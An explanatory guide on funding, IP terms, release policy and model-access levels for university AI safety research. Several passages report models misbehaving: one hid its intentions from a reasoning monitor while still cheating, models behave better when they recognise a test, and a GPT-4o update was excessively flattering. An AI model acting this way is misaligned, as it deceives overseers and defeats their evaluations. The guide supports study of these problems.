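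AISI was more flexible than these deadlines suggest. It told applicants that they could include recruitment in their timetables and ask for a later start, and that it would not reject a strong proposal solely because the team needed to hire. The funding agreement is typically not negotiable, so a team needs to ask for a later start in its application. A team can also assign the first few months' work to someone the university already employs and bring in the new postdoc later. If the project needs ethics approval, the application should say so, because AISI decides case by case whether funding can start without it.

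The awards are also too short to fund a whole doctorate. AISI recommended four to six months for projects that it funded directly and six to 24 months for the programme as a whole. Its cost guidance assumed the shorter period and therefore excluded long-term equipment. Even a 24-month award covers only half of a four-year doctorate, and AISI would pay for a student only during the project.

If a group has no other grant that would support a student after the award ends, the department can guarantee the rest of the student's funding before recruiting. At an assumed £40,000 a year, guaranteeing two more years for a student on a 24-month award would commit the department to up to £80,000. The department would pay only what the student's supervisor failed to raise elsewhere, so a department with several such students would probably spend less than the total it guaranteed. Alternatively, the group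 could use the award to pay an existing student for a self-contained study that becomes one chapter of the thesis.

The rule that ends the agreement when the lead researcher changes university can do more damage. If the lead left after seven months of the £600,000 project described above, the university would lose the remaining £250,000 and still be waiting for £100,000 that it had already spent. The postdocs might lose their jobs even though they had stayed. The rule protects the funder, which chose a particular person and does not want to pay for a project without a leader. But a funder could get the same protection from a right to approve a successor.

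Before signing, a university should therefore ask whether the funders would accept a named co-lead as a replacement, or make a new agreement with the researcher's next employer for the unspent money. In the Systemic AI Safety Grants, a co-lead based abroad could not take over from a British lead who stepped down, so a team needed a second person in Britain.

A departing lead might also keep a part-time contract with the old university until the project ends. This might satisfy AISI's requirement for an employment contract, but the university should get AISI's written agreement before the researcher leaves.

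## Who owns and may use the results

After its funding ends, a project leaves behind mostly intellectual property (IP), meaning creations and inventions that the law lets someone control. Funding agreements distinguish background IP, which a party brings into the project, from foreground IP, which the project creates.

Safety research produces several kinds of intellectual property, which the law protects differently. Copyright protects code from the moment someone writes it, and usually protects evaluation tasks, the problems researchers give a model to test it. In Britain and the European Union, a separate right can protect a dataset that took substantial investment to assemble. A patent can cover a method, such as a new way of monitoring a model, but only if the university applies for one and pays the fees.

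Trained model variants are harder to classify. When researchers further train an open-weight model, the new weights derive from the developer's, and the developer's licence usually still applies. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence of 2024, for example, requires anyone who distributes such a variant to begin its name with "Llama". It is unclear whether copyright protects weights. In the United States, text that a model produces without a human author has no copyright, so a university that publishes a file of a model's replies may be unable to stop anyone from copying it.

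### Owning a result and being licensed to use it

The owner of a result can use it, sell it, license it to others or keep it private, while a licensee can do only what the licence permits. *Model Collaboration Agreement 6 for a Knowledge Transfer Partnership* (2018), a British template for projects in which a graduate works with a company, gives the company ownership of the results and lets the university use them for academic and research purposes. Under those terms, a professor could build on the project's code in later research but could not release it as open source or give it to another company.

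Owning a result is worth less if the owner has already granted someone else a broad licence. A licence is irrevocable if the owner cannot withdraw it, and sub-licensable if the licensee can pass the rights on. CRANE's *Sub-Award Agreement* (2026), from a British research programme coordinated by Oxford, contains a narrow licence that covers only academic and non-commercial research and that the licensee cannot transfer or sub-license. A company may pay for that research, provided it gains no rights to the results.

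### What the funders require

| Programme | Owner of the results | What others receive | Duty to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | The recipient that created them | Whatever the recipient releases to the public | Reasonable efforts to disseminate; software as open source |
| Alignment Project (UK government agreement) | The university | A broad, sub-licensable licence for the government | None in the IP clause |
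| AI Forge | Depends on the subcontract | Use by forum participants, preferably by everyone | Permissive open-source licence expected |
| US federal grant | The university, if it claims the invention | A licence for government purposes | None under the patent rules |
| Gates Foundation | Normally the university | Public reuse of papers | Papers under an open licence; data made available |

For the Systemic AI Safety Grants, AISI requires recipients to make "every reasonable effort" to share what they learn, and to release any software under an open-source licence, unless UK Research and Innovation agrees otherwise in writing. AISI does not specify which licence, so a group that does not want a company to sell a closed version of its tool can choose a copyleft licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. A permissive licence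 would let a company build the code into a closed product.

Outside partners in these grants agree on intellectual property among themselves. A developer that contributes model credits as a project partner could ask for rights in the results, so the university needs to settle those rights before accepting the credits.

DSIT, AISI's parent department, uses its standard agreement only for the Alignment Project work that it funds itself, and other funders in the coalition may use different terms. Under DSIT's agreement, the university owns everything it produces and grants DSIT a non-exclusive, irrevocable, royalty-free, worldwide licence. DSIT may use the material "for the purpose of supporting other projects", and the definition of use includes publishing, sub-licensing and selling it.

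That agreement's licence covers all material that the university or its staff produce "during the Funding Period", not only the funded work. Read literally, it would include software that an unrelated department wrote in the same six months. A court might well read it more narrowly, because the agreement separately defines unconnected work as background IP. But that definition protects the university's ownership of the work and does not clearly exclude it from the licence.

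The university also needs DSIT's written consent before selling or transferring any asset that it acquired or improved with the grant. Assets are defined to include anything "developed using the Grant", which could cover the software. The university accepts the money on the basis that the funded work is non-commercial, so it should take advice before selling a tool and keep any sales separate from the project. AISI has told applicants that decisions on commercialisation will probably be case by case.

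AI Forge has become more specific about licences since it began. In June 2026, DARPA preferred a liberal licence such as the MIT License. Later guidance from GovSignals encourages Apache 2.0 and requires government approval for an equivalent licence. Both licences are permissive, but Apache 2.0 expressly gives users a licence to any contributors' patents that the code would otherwise infringe, while the MIT License does not mention patents. Applicants must also disclose their background IP, including earlier federally funded work that they have already released.

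### Bayh-Dole and foundation policies

For inventions made under American federal grants, the main law is the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980. It lets a university keep title to an invention that public money paid for, on conditions:

1. The university reports the invention to the agency within two months of the inventor reporting it to the university's patent staff.
2. It normally has two years after that to decide whether to keep title.
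3. If it keeps title, it normally has a year to file for a patent, or less if publication has started a legal deadline.
4. It shares any royalties with the inventors and spends the rest, after expenses, on research or education.

The government receives a non-exclusive, royalty-free licence to use the invention or have contractors use it on its behalf. A university that misses a deadline can lose title. The agency can also "march in" and require the university to license the invention to someone else, for example if nobody is making practical use of it. No agency used this power in the law's first four decades.

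The Act covers inventions that are or may be patentable. Under the general federal grant rules, the university can hold copyright in its code, and the agency may use the code, and let others use it, for federal purposes. So the government could give the code to a defence contractor working on a government system, but could not rely on this right to help a developer improve a commercial chatbot. The rules for AI Forge may differ, because DARPA often uses a type of agreement to which Bayh-Dole does not automatically apply. A university should ask Riverside Research, the programme's administrator, which rules its subcontract will follow.

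Foundations with open-access policies are usually more concerned with papers and data than with patents. Since January 2025, the Gates Foundation has required grantees to post preprints under the Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY) or an equivalent, and to make the underlying data available. Anyone may then reuse the paper, even commercially, if they credit the authors. The foundation is not a major funder of AI safety, but open-access policies like this one commonly leave software and patent rights unsettled. Creative Commons advises against using its licences for software. CC BY also gives no patent rights, so a method described in a freely reusable paper could still be under patent.

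### The developer's terms of use

A university also has to comply with the model's terms of use. Under OpenAI's business terms of November 2023, customers own the outputs they generate but may not use them to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. The company made an exception for models that mainly classify or organise data, if customers do not distribute or sell them to others.

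Developers set such terms because a rival can train a cheaper model to imitate a better one by collecting its replies in bulk, a technique called distillation. Developers have a fair commercial interest in preventing this, but the same terms can affect research that poses no such threat. For example, a university might use a model's replies to train a small classifier that recognises deception, which probably would not compete with a chatbot. But OpenAI's exception for classifiers suggests that the company thought some of them might compete, and the exception does not allow the university to distribute them.

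These are terms of a contract, so breaking them is different from infringing copyright. The university or researcher who opened the account agreed to them and could lose access for releasing the classifier, but a stranger who downloads it probably has not agreed to them. Terms also change, so a group should save a dated copy of those it accepted and check the current version before publishing.

### A deception detector under each set of terms

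Suppose a university group builds a tool that detects deception in a closed model. It consists of code that prompts the model, 20,000 of the model's replies labelled as honest or deceptive, and a small classifier trained on those replies. The code uses a library that a postdoc wrote before the project began. The table shows who would own and could use these materials under each funder's terms, leaving aside the developer's terms for now.

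| Terms | Who may use the tool? | Who may sell it? | May a rival developer have it? | May the group publish the code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Anyone, after release | Anyone who follows the open-source licence | Yes | Yes, and normally it must |
| Alignment Project (DSIT) | The university, DSIT and anyone either of them licenses | The university, perhaps with DSIT's consent; DSIT and its sub-licensees | Yes, if the university or DSIT licenses it | Probably, after checking with the funder |
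| AI Forge | Anyone, after open-source release | Anyone who follows the licence | Yes | Yes, and the programme expects it |
| US federal grant | The university, its licensees, and the government for its own purposes | The university and its licensees | Only if the university licenses or releases it | Yes, but it should first decide whether to seek a patent |
| Gates-style policy | Anyone may reuse the paper; the university decides on the code | The university and its licensees | It can use the paper, and the code if the university releases it | Yes |

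The developer's terms could change several of these answers. If the group trained the classifier on replies it obtained under OpenAI's 2023 terms, publishing the code that sends the questions would be fairly safe, but distributing the classifier might breach the contract. A group with a Systemic AI Safety Grant could then have promised the funder to release its software as open source and promised the developer not to distribute part of it. It is unclear whether a classifier's weights count as software, so the group should ask both parties before it starts collecting replies.

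The group could publish the code and the training recipe without the classifier. Other researchers could then build their own, but they would need accounts with the developer and would have to accept the same terms. The group could also retrain the classifier on replies from an open-weight model whose licence allows it. It could distribute that version freely, but the retrained classifier might be worse at detecting deception in the closed model. Written permission from the developer is better than either option, if the group can get it.

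The group also needs to check who owns the postdoc's library. If the postdoc wrote it at another university, that university may own it, in which case the group cannot release or license it without permission. Replacing a small library might take a week at the start of the project, but much longer once every experiment depends on it.

A developer may particularly dislike its rivals using a tool built to expose its own model, but an open-source licence cannot exclude specific companies or uses. Under the Systemic AI Safety Grants or AI Forge, the group would need the funder to agree to an exception before it could keep a developer's rivals from using the tool.

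### Can the Alignment Project pass results to developers?

Backing the Alignment Project does not give OpenAI, Anthropic or the other companies in the coalition a licence to its results. DSIT holds the licence under its own agreement, but could sub-license a result to any of them if doing so supported "other projects", a phrase the agreement does not define. Joint testing of a new model by AISI and a developer would presumably qualify. A developer's routine product work is less clearly covered, although the inclusion of sales "for use by any person" supports a broad reading. The IP clause does not require DSIT to consult the university or tell it who has received a sub-licence.

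There are good reasons for DSIT to have this power. Developers are best able to act on a detector's findings, and the tool protects nobody if it stays in a university's repository. If the group loses interest or the lead researcher leaves, DSIT can give the code to someone who will maintain it. The licence makes little practical difference to a group that already plans to release everything as open source.

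DSIT's right to sub-license the detector matters more if the university hopes to sell it. Suppose a spin-out company expects four developers to pay £50,000 a year each. If DSIT sub-licensed the detector to two of them for free, the company's expected annual income would fall from £200,000 to £100,000. An investor would notice this risk before putting in money, even if DSIT had no intention of granting such sub-licences.

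Giving a developer the detector also creates a scientific risk, because the developer can train its model until the detector stops finding anything. That may mean the model has become honest, or only that it has learnt to deceive in ways the detector misses. In a related experiment reported in 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model against a monitor that read its written reasoning, and the model learnt to hide its intentions and continued to cheat. Open release creates the same risk, so restricting sub-licences helps only if the group also keeps part of its test private.

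Developers should eventually have the tool, so it makes sense to restrict only when they get it. DSIT could agree not to sub-license a detector to the developer of the model under study until the group has finished its tests. This would put little burden on the programme and would prevent the developer from adjusting its model to a test still in progress.

### Releasing attack data and capability tests

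An open-source requirement is hardest to defend for attack data, such as a collection of prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Publishing the collection helps other researchers repeat the study and developers fix their models, but it also gives the prompts to anyone who wants to misuse a model, including open-weight models, which nobody can fix once people have downloaded them. Opponents of secrecy argue that similar prompts already circulate online, which is often true of simple tricks but less so of prompts from an automated method that finds new ones every day.

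Publishing capability tests, which measure what a model can do, creates a different problem. A developer may train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and later models may score well because they have seen the answers. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on new problems written to match a popular public test and found that several model families did noticeably worse on them. If this happened with a dangerous-capability test, it would overstate the danger, but it would be worse with an honesty test because the model would look safer than it is.

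A group can publish part of a test and keep the rest private. A group with 5,000 test conversations might release 1,000 with all the code and let other laboratories use the remaining 4,000 under an agreement. If the group divided the conversations at random, and a later model behaves honestly in 95% of the public ones but 70% of the private ones, the developer has probably trained on the public set. Readers cannot check the private conversations, so somebody outside the group should be able to inspect them.

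Funders' terms give researchers some freedom to withhold results. The Systemic AI Safety Grants require software to be open source, but require only reasonable efforts to disseminate everything else. A collection of prompts is arguably data, but a program that generates attacks is clearly software, and a group that wants to withhold it needs UK Research and Innovation's written agreement. Some researchers would prefer to publish such a program under a licence that forbids harmful uses, but criminals would ignore the restriction. The licence would also not meet the grants' requirement, because the usual definition of open source rules out restrictions on use.

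DSIT's agreement gives it the right to use the material, including the right to publish it, so DSIT could release an attack dataset that the researchers wanted to keep private. As the parent department of a security institute, DSIT is unlikely to do this carelessly, but the university should still ask for a veto over the release of hazardous material.

### Do patents help safety methods spread?

The usual argument for university patents comes from medicine, where a company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars testing a drug and won't do so if a competitor can copy it the next day. The Bayh-Dole Act rests largely on this reasoning. Most AI safety methods need much less investment after the research is finished, and a developer's engineers may be able to try one within days of reading the paper, so a patent mainly adds a negotiation before they can use it.

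Patenting can also deter other researchers. American courts recognise only a very narrow research exemption, so a laboratory that tests a patented detector could in theory be infringing. Universities rarely sue each other over this, but the risk may lead a cautious developer to choose a worse method that is free to use. A patent application also commonly takes two years or more, by which time the method may be obsolete.

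Patents can still be useful when turning a method into a dependable product is expensive, as with specialised hardware that verifies how a chip is being used. A university might also patent a method to license it free to anyone who meets a safety condition, such as publishing test results. Volvo patented the three-point seat belt and let other carmakers use the design, which shows that ownership need not prevent adoption. But a patent owner can change its mind or sell the patent, so a free licence should be irrevocable.

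For most software methods, publishing is better than patenting because it costs almost nothing and generally prevents anyone else from later patenting the same idea. A group that wants a patent must decide before it publishes. In Europe, an inventor's own paper can make the invention unpatentable, while American law usually allows a year after publication to apply. AI Forge applicants do not need to search for conflicting patents at the abstract stage, but a group should do so before spending a year building on somebody else's method.

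### Clauses to ask for

The Alignment Project's agreement is typically not negotiable, but DSIT's funding letter has a section for amendments to the standard terms, and its published example uses that section to shorten a notice period. A research office can therefore ask to add a short clarification there, and should do so while the team is still revising its proposal. If the funder won't amend the agreement, the university can ask it to confirm in writing how it reads the disputed words.

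The university should attach a list of its background IP (existing code, data and methods) to the agreement and state that these remain their owners' property. The definition of background IP should also cover work done outside the project after it starts. The British nuclear waste body's definition (NWS, 2024) includes IP that either party "or any student" creates outside the agreement, which protects a doctoral student's separate research. Any licence to background IP should cover only what others need to use the project's results.

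Under a federal grant, the list should record which methods worked before the award began. The Bayh-Dole Act covers an invention that researchers first get working under the grant, even if they had the idea earlier, so a dated record can prevent a dispute over whether the Act applies.

For foreground IP, the university should seek terms along these lines:

- The university owns the results, and the funder's licence covers only results created in the course of the funded activities.
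- The funder may sub-license the results for public-interest research and safety testing, and will tell the university who receives them.
- The funder will not pass a test to the developer of the model under study before the university has finished using it.
- The university may release its software under an open-source licence of its choice.
- Neither party will publish material that the other reasonably considers hazardous until they have agreed how to handle it.

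The last of these should apply only to specified material, such as working attack prompts, and leave the researchers free to report what they found. It must not be used to suppress an embarrassing result.

Contracts need to define model-derived artefacts separately, because standard IP clauses often predate them. These artefacts include a model's replies, the labels researchers add, classifiers trained on the replies, fine-tuned variants, and measurements of a model's internal computations. A general clause on improvements can assign them to the wrong party. Award terms from STFC (2026), a British research council, count improvements to a company's background IP, and works derived from it, as that company's results. In a contract with a developer, similar wording could give the developer ownership of a fine-tuned variant, and perhaps even of a detector that the university built to test the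 model.

The university should instead ask the developer to agree that owning the model gives it no claim to these artefacts, except to its own weights inside a fine-tuned variant. The agreement should state that a classifier built for safety testing is not a competing model and that the university may distribute it. It should also let the university publish enough of the model's replies to support its findings, and keep and use the replies after its access ends.

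## Deciding what model access a project needs

A research group should work out what access its study needs before it approaches a developer, and preferably before it writes the grant application. Asking for too much can waste months, because developers guard the deeper kinds of access closely. Asking for too little leads to a paper that cannot support its own conclusions. The following steps find the least access that will answer a question:

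1. Write the paper's main claim as one sentence.
2. Decide what the team would have to observe, or change, to discover that the claim is false.
3. Choose the lowest level of access at which the team can do that.
4. Check whether an open-weight model could stand in for the closed one, in which case the team needs nobody's permission.
5. Run a small pilot, and ask for deeper access only if the pilot leaves explanations that deeper access could separate.

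A small change in the wording of a claim can change what model access a team needs to test it. A team can test "the chatbot refuses to write malware" by asking the chatbot to write some. To test "the model cannot write malware", the team needs a version without safety training, because a model that refuses may still be able to do it.

### The levels of access

Structured access lets outsiders do specified research on a closed model without receiving its weights. The table lists levels of access from least to most. Answering a question in the last column requires at least the access in the next row.

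| Access | A safety question it can answer | One it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat or API | How often does the model give dangerous medical advice? | How close does it come to a harmful answer that it rarely gives? |
| API with token probabilities and fixed versions | How close does it come to that answer? | How little extra training removes the model's safeguards? |
| Fine-tuning (further training on the researchers' own examples) | How little extra training removes them? | Did the model refuse a request, or did a separate filter block it? |
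| Versions without safety training or filters | Which of the two stopped the request? | Does the model recognise a test without mentioning it? |
| Internal activations (the values a model computes while it works) | Does it recognise the test? | Could a thief with a copy of the model edit out its safeguards? |
| Full weights | Could the thief do so? | Did the developer train the model on the test questions? |
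| Training data and internal records | Did the developer train on them? | How does the finished model treat users nobody anticipated? |

A token is a word or part of a word, and a model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and picking one. If a model gives a harmful one-word answer once in 10,000 replies, a team needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With an API that reports the probability of even such unlikely tokens, the team can get that rate from one query. This helps less with longer answers, because a model can phrase the same harmful advice in many ways.

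The order is approximate. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) class a version without safety training as black-box access, because researchers still only send prompts and read outputs. They put fine-tuning in a deeper "grey-box" category. A developer may still be more nervous about sharing the version without safety training than about allowing fine-tuning, because that version would help a malicious user immediately. Training records don't really give a deeper view of the model, and a team may need them even if it otherwise needs only ordinary queries.

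### What researchers lacked in 2023

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) studied the kinds of model access that safety researchers used and those they lacked. They reviewed 66 papers, drawn from safety papers that five AI organisations had published since 2020 and papers that cited them, and interviewed 12 researchers.

Of the 18 papers by academics, ten studied open models, five used an API, two combined several kinds of access, and one used a model the researchers had built. Of the 37 papers from companies, 26 studied the company's own models. None of the 44 papers on alignment or interpretability relied on an API alone, whereas five of the 15 on evaluation did. The search began with the publications of AI organisations, so it probably overstates how common internal access is among safety researchers.

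A count of published papers also leaves out studies that nobody could do. Seven interviewees, all academics, said access was a major factor in which projects they pursued. Eight complained about missing information, such as how a developer had trained a model or even which model was answering their queries.

Bucknall and Trager proposed that developers build a "research API", with the most sensitive features reserved for trusted researchers. It would offer:

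- information about each model's size, training data and fine-tuning
- token probabilities, and control over how the model picks among tokens
- old versions that stay available after new ones appear
- fine-tuning, with an explanation of the method
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size.

They left out access to internal activations and weights, which they considered too sensitive while the methods that use them were immature.

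In August 2023, OpenAI was the only one of three large developers to offer fine-tuning as standard or to return token probabilities through its API, and it returned them for at most the five most likely tokens. A year later, *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) found that many developers' APIs allowed fine-tuning. Researchers still often had no access to filters or to base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Access also narrowed in one respect, since OpenAI's first reasoning models did not return token probabilities.

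Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought that no interpretability technique was ready for the largest models, but in 2025 Anthropic examined the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. There is now much less reason to leave activations out of a research API.

Universities also cannot easily predict what access a developer will grant. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, called developers' access decisions "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical substantiation". They suggested that each developer publish a grid showing which groups may have which kinds of access, and why.

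### The case against relying on outputs

An audit is a structured check on whether a system meets a standard. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors cannot check this properly if they see only inputs and outputs. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so a clean result may only mean that they missed the prompts that would have exposed a problem. They could easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

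White-box access, which covers a model's weights and internal computations, gives auditors better tools. They can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a forbidden answer, instead of guessing, and fine-tune the model to see whether a suppressed ability returns. They can also look for evidence that a fault is absent, such as pandering to users' politics. Outputs can only provide examples of the model behaving well. If a classifier trained on the model's activations cannot distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, auditors have a stronger reason to think that the model does not adapt to their politics. This is not proof, because a better classifier might succeed.

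Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, partly so that auditors can concentrate on what the developer has not tested.

The main objections concern security and trade secrets. A leaked model could help criminals, and a leaked training method could help rivals. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection:

- **Technical:** researchers send their analyses to the developer's servers, and the weights never leave.
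- **Physical:** auditors work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as nuclear inspectors visit the plants they inspect.
- **Legal:** contracts and professional rules punish leaks, as they do in financial auditing.

These answers are good but incomplete. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some internal measurements would let a recipient reconstruct weights, and that nobody yet knows how to build an interface that is both flexible and secure. Charnock and colleagues point out that even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. Universities are especially hard to secure because they are open and students come and go. A secure room is also of limited use to a doctoral student who needs to run experiments every day for a year. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests frontier models and would benefit from deeper access, although that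 does not make the technical argument wrong.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because outputs show how a system will behave in practice and the same test works on models of any design. This is compatible with much of what Casper and colleagues say. Testing outputs can prove that a fault exists but can't rule one out, however many good outputs the model produces. University researchers who are looking for faults can therefore do a great deal with an ordinary account, but those who want to certify a model as safe need more access.

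When Casper and colleagues wrote, every known outside audit of a leading closed model had been black-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still describes black-box access as typical of most outside evaluations. Some evaluators can now read the raw reasoning a model writes before its answer. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access and treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. The code does not give any particular professor a right to access.

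### Substitutes that need no developer's consent

With an open-weight model, a university has almost everything in the table except the training data and internal records. A few projects release those as well, including the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. The main obstacle is hardware, because the largest open models need several GPUs just to run.

Public programs can help supply computing time. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers in the United States time on public and donated machines. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 GPUs, and Dawn in Cambridge. Researchers have to apply for time on these machines, and a group should apply when it applies for its grant, not after winning the money. Some developers have contributed to NAIRR, so a group should check who donated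 its allocation.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, an NSF-funded service based at Northeastern University, runs large open-weight models on shared machines. A researcher writes a short program specifying which activations to read or alter, and the service runs it and returns the results. A laboratory without a suitable GPU can therefore study a model's internal computations. The service cannot provide access to the internals of closed models. A group that relies on it should also download the model's weights, in case the service stops hosting the model.

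In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, using an index that combines many tests. Closed models kept their lead in 2026, and the lag on a particular skill can be much longer than average. A group can estimate the lag in its subject by running its own test on the open model and on several versions of a closed model with known release dates. If the open model matches a closed version released eight months before it, the lag for that task is about eight months.

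A short lag does not guarantee that findings will carry over. They are most likely to carry over when they concern something the models share, such as a weakness in a common training method, and when they hold across open models from several developers. Casper and colleagues note, for example, that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open models.

Findings from an open model are unlikely to carry over to a closed one when they depend on one developer's safety training or filters, or on an ability that the open model lacks. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees wanted to study how models keep track of what a variable such as *x* stands for. The open models of the time did this poorly, so there was little point in looking for the mechanism inside them. A group can partly check whether a finding carries over by using it to predict the closed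 model's answers to a set of prompts, then sending those prompts through an ordinary account.

### Costing a study of test awareness

Suppose a group wants to know whether a model behaves better when it detects a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models can often recognise tests and that larger models do so more reliably. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's outputs mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

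The cheaper design uses only the outputs of a closed model. The group writes 500 tasks in which the model could cheat, for instance by inventing a result. Each task has three versions: one that looks like a test, one that looks like ordinary work, and a control that also looks like ordinary work but has unrelated changes in wording. The model responds to each version ten times, so a full run produces 15,000 replies. A second model grades each reply for cheating, then for signs of test awareness on a seven-point scale like the one in *Value Leakage* (2026).

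The more expensive design uses the activations of an open-weight model. The group collects the same 15,000 replies and trains a classifier to find the internal pattern that distinguishes tests from ordinary work. It then strengthens or weakens that pattern and checks whether the model cheats more or less. The group runs 12 such settings and, as controls, 12 random alterations of the same size. At 2,000 replies each, these add 48,000 replies.

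| | Outputs of a closed model | Activations of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 45,000 | 63,000 |
| Cost of producing them | $1,575 | $4,200 |
| Cost of grading them | $2,025 | $2,835 |
| Staff | $34,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $37,600 | $107,035 |

All the prices and speeds behind these figures are assumptions, which a group should replace with its own:

- **Queries:** A prompt has 2,000 tokens and a reply 1,000. The developer charges $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. The group runs the closed-model experiment three times, as a pilot, a main study and a repeat a month later.
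- **Grading:** The grading model charges the same prices. It grades each reply twice, reading 3,500 tokens and writing 200 each time.
- **Computing:** A rented server with eight GPUs produces 500 tokens a second while recording activations, so 63,000 replies take 35 hours, or 280 GPU-hours. Failed runs and training the classifier multiply this by five, and a GPU-hour costs $3.
- **Staff:** A postdoc costs $10,000 a month including overheads, and an engineer $12,000. The closed-model study needs the postdoc for three months. The open-weight study needs the postdoc for six months and the engineer for three. In each study, two assistants spend 50 hours apiece checking 600 replies by hand, at $40 an hour.

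Staff account for at least 90% of the cost of each design. Free public computing would save only $4,200 here, though it would matter far more to a group that wanted to retrain the model. If each reply ran to 10,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning, and the grader read only the final 1,000, the closed-model study would cost about $10,000 more and the open-weight study about $38,000 more.

The cheaper study can show that the closed model cheats less when a task looks like a test. If it cheats in 10% of replies to apparent tests and 15% of replies to apparent work, the margin of error on the five-point difference is between 1.3 and 4 points, depending on how similar the ten replies to each prompt are. But the study cannot show that recognising the test caused the difference, because the test versions may also differ in tone or difficulty. The awareness scores cannot show this either,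 because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 finding that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested.

Researchers can test the cause directly by altering activations. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its activations, they made it behave during a test as it did with real users. But they had created the behaviour deliberately, so a naturally occurring version might be harder to find.

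The group should start with the outputs study and run it on both models, since adding the open one costs little. If both models cheat less when a task looks like a test, the internal experiment is worth paying for. If only the closed model does, studying the open one won't show why, and the group has a specific reason to ask the developer for access to the closed model's activations.

### When the access does not fit the claim

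An unannounced update can make a result impossible to repeat. Suppose the group measures a cheating rate of 15% in March, and another laboratory measures 9% in May. The first result may have been wrong, or the developer may have changed the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering, so anyone who had measured flattery in that version could soon no longer test it.

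A fixed version name helps others repeat a study but does not guarantee that they can. Harrington and Vermeulen found that most of the developers they examined were not open enough about versions, or about the filters and other components around a model. A developer can change a filter without changing the version name. It can also retire the version before anyone tries to repeat the study, unless the access agreement prevents this.

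Researchers can limit the effect of model updates on an experiment by mixing its conditions. If the group sends prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like real work in random order throughout, an update affects both kinds about equally. If it sends all the tests in the first week and all the work in the second, an update between them could create a difference unrelated to test awareness. The group can also send the same 200 simple prompts every day and investigate if the answers suddenly change. It should keep every reply with its date, version name and settings, so that others can at least check the analysis after the model is no longer available.

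The other common mismatch is a claim about what causes a model's behaviour that rests only on its outputs. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who tried to explain a model's odd behaviour as a result of training on human feedback. After publication, the author learned from several credible sources that the developer had not trained the model that way. The explanations no longer made sense, although the observations still held. Asking the model to explain itself is no substitute for access, because models' accounts of their own reasoning are often inaccurate.

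In the test-awareness study, a group that can see only the model's outputs can report that the model cheated less when the prompt resembled a test. To claim that the model "hid its behaviour because it knew it was being watched", the group needs access to the model's activations. Without that access, it needs to make a weaker claim.

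## Access agreements and legal protection for researchers

Most university researchers who study a closed model open an account and accept the developer's standard terms, which the developer can change. Some get free credits, and a few sign an agreement that gives them deeper access or exempts them from a rule. These arrangements differ mainly in how easily the developer can end them.

### Who can grant access

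Only the developer can let outsiders see a closed model's internal computations or use it without its filters. Researchers can get ordinary access from other organisations, including cloud companies that resell some models and public programmes, such as NAIRR, that pass on credits donated by developers. The developer's usage policy normally applies whoever supplies the access.

An informal promise of access is a weak basis for a thesis. If a company's engineer offers a professor the use of an unreleased model, the offer may lapse when the engineer leaves unless someone with authority to bind the company has signed it. A university also cannot enforce terms that a student accepted through a personal account. If a grant or degree depends on the access, the university should hold the account and sign any agreement.

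### What the developers' programmes offer

OpenAI and Anthropic give credits to outside safety researchers. The table draws on OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, OpenAI's call for applications, and Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | People at universities, other research organisations and non-profits that do research | Researchers on topics that Anthropic considers a high priority |
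| Credits | Up to $1,000, valid for 12 months | Normally $1,000, more in rare cases |
| Models | Public models only | Standard public models only |
| Topics | Alignment, fairness, social effects, interpretability, misuse, robustness and related subjects | AI safety and alignment |
| Decisions | Every three months, by email | Every month, with no reply to unsuccessful applicants |
| Exemption from the usage policy | None | None through the programme |

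Both programmes are small. The test-awareness study costed earlier would incur $3,600 in model charges, of which $1,000 would cover just over a quarter. OpenAI's programme can also be slow. A group that applies just after the March review waits until June for the next one, then typically another four to six weeks for the credits. The credits do not transfer if the researcher moves to another university.

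Anthropic may reject an application for any reason and does not explain its decisions. It has a practical reason for this, since it sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week, but a rejected applicant who has criticised the company cannot tell whether the criticism affected the decision.

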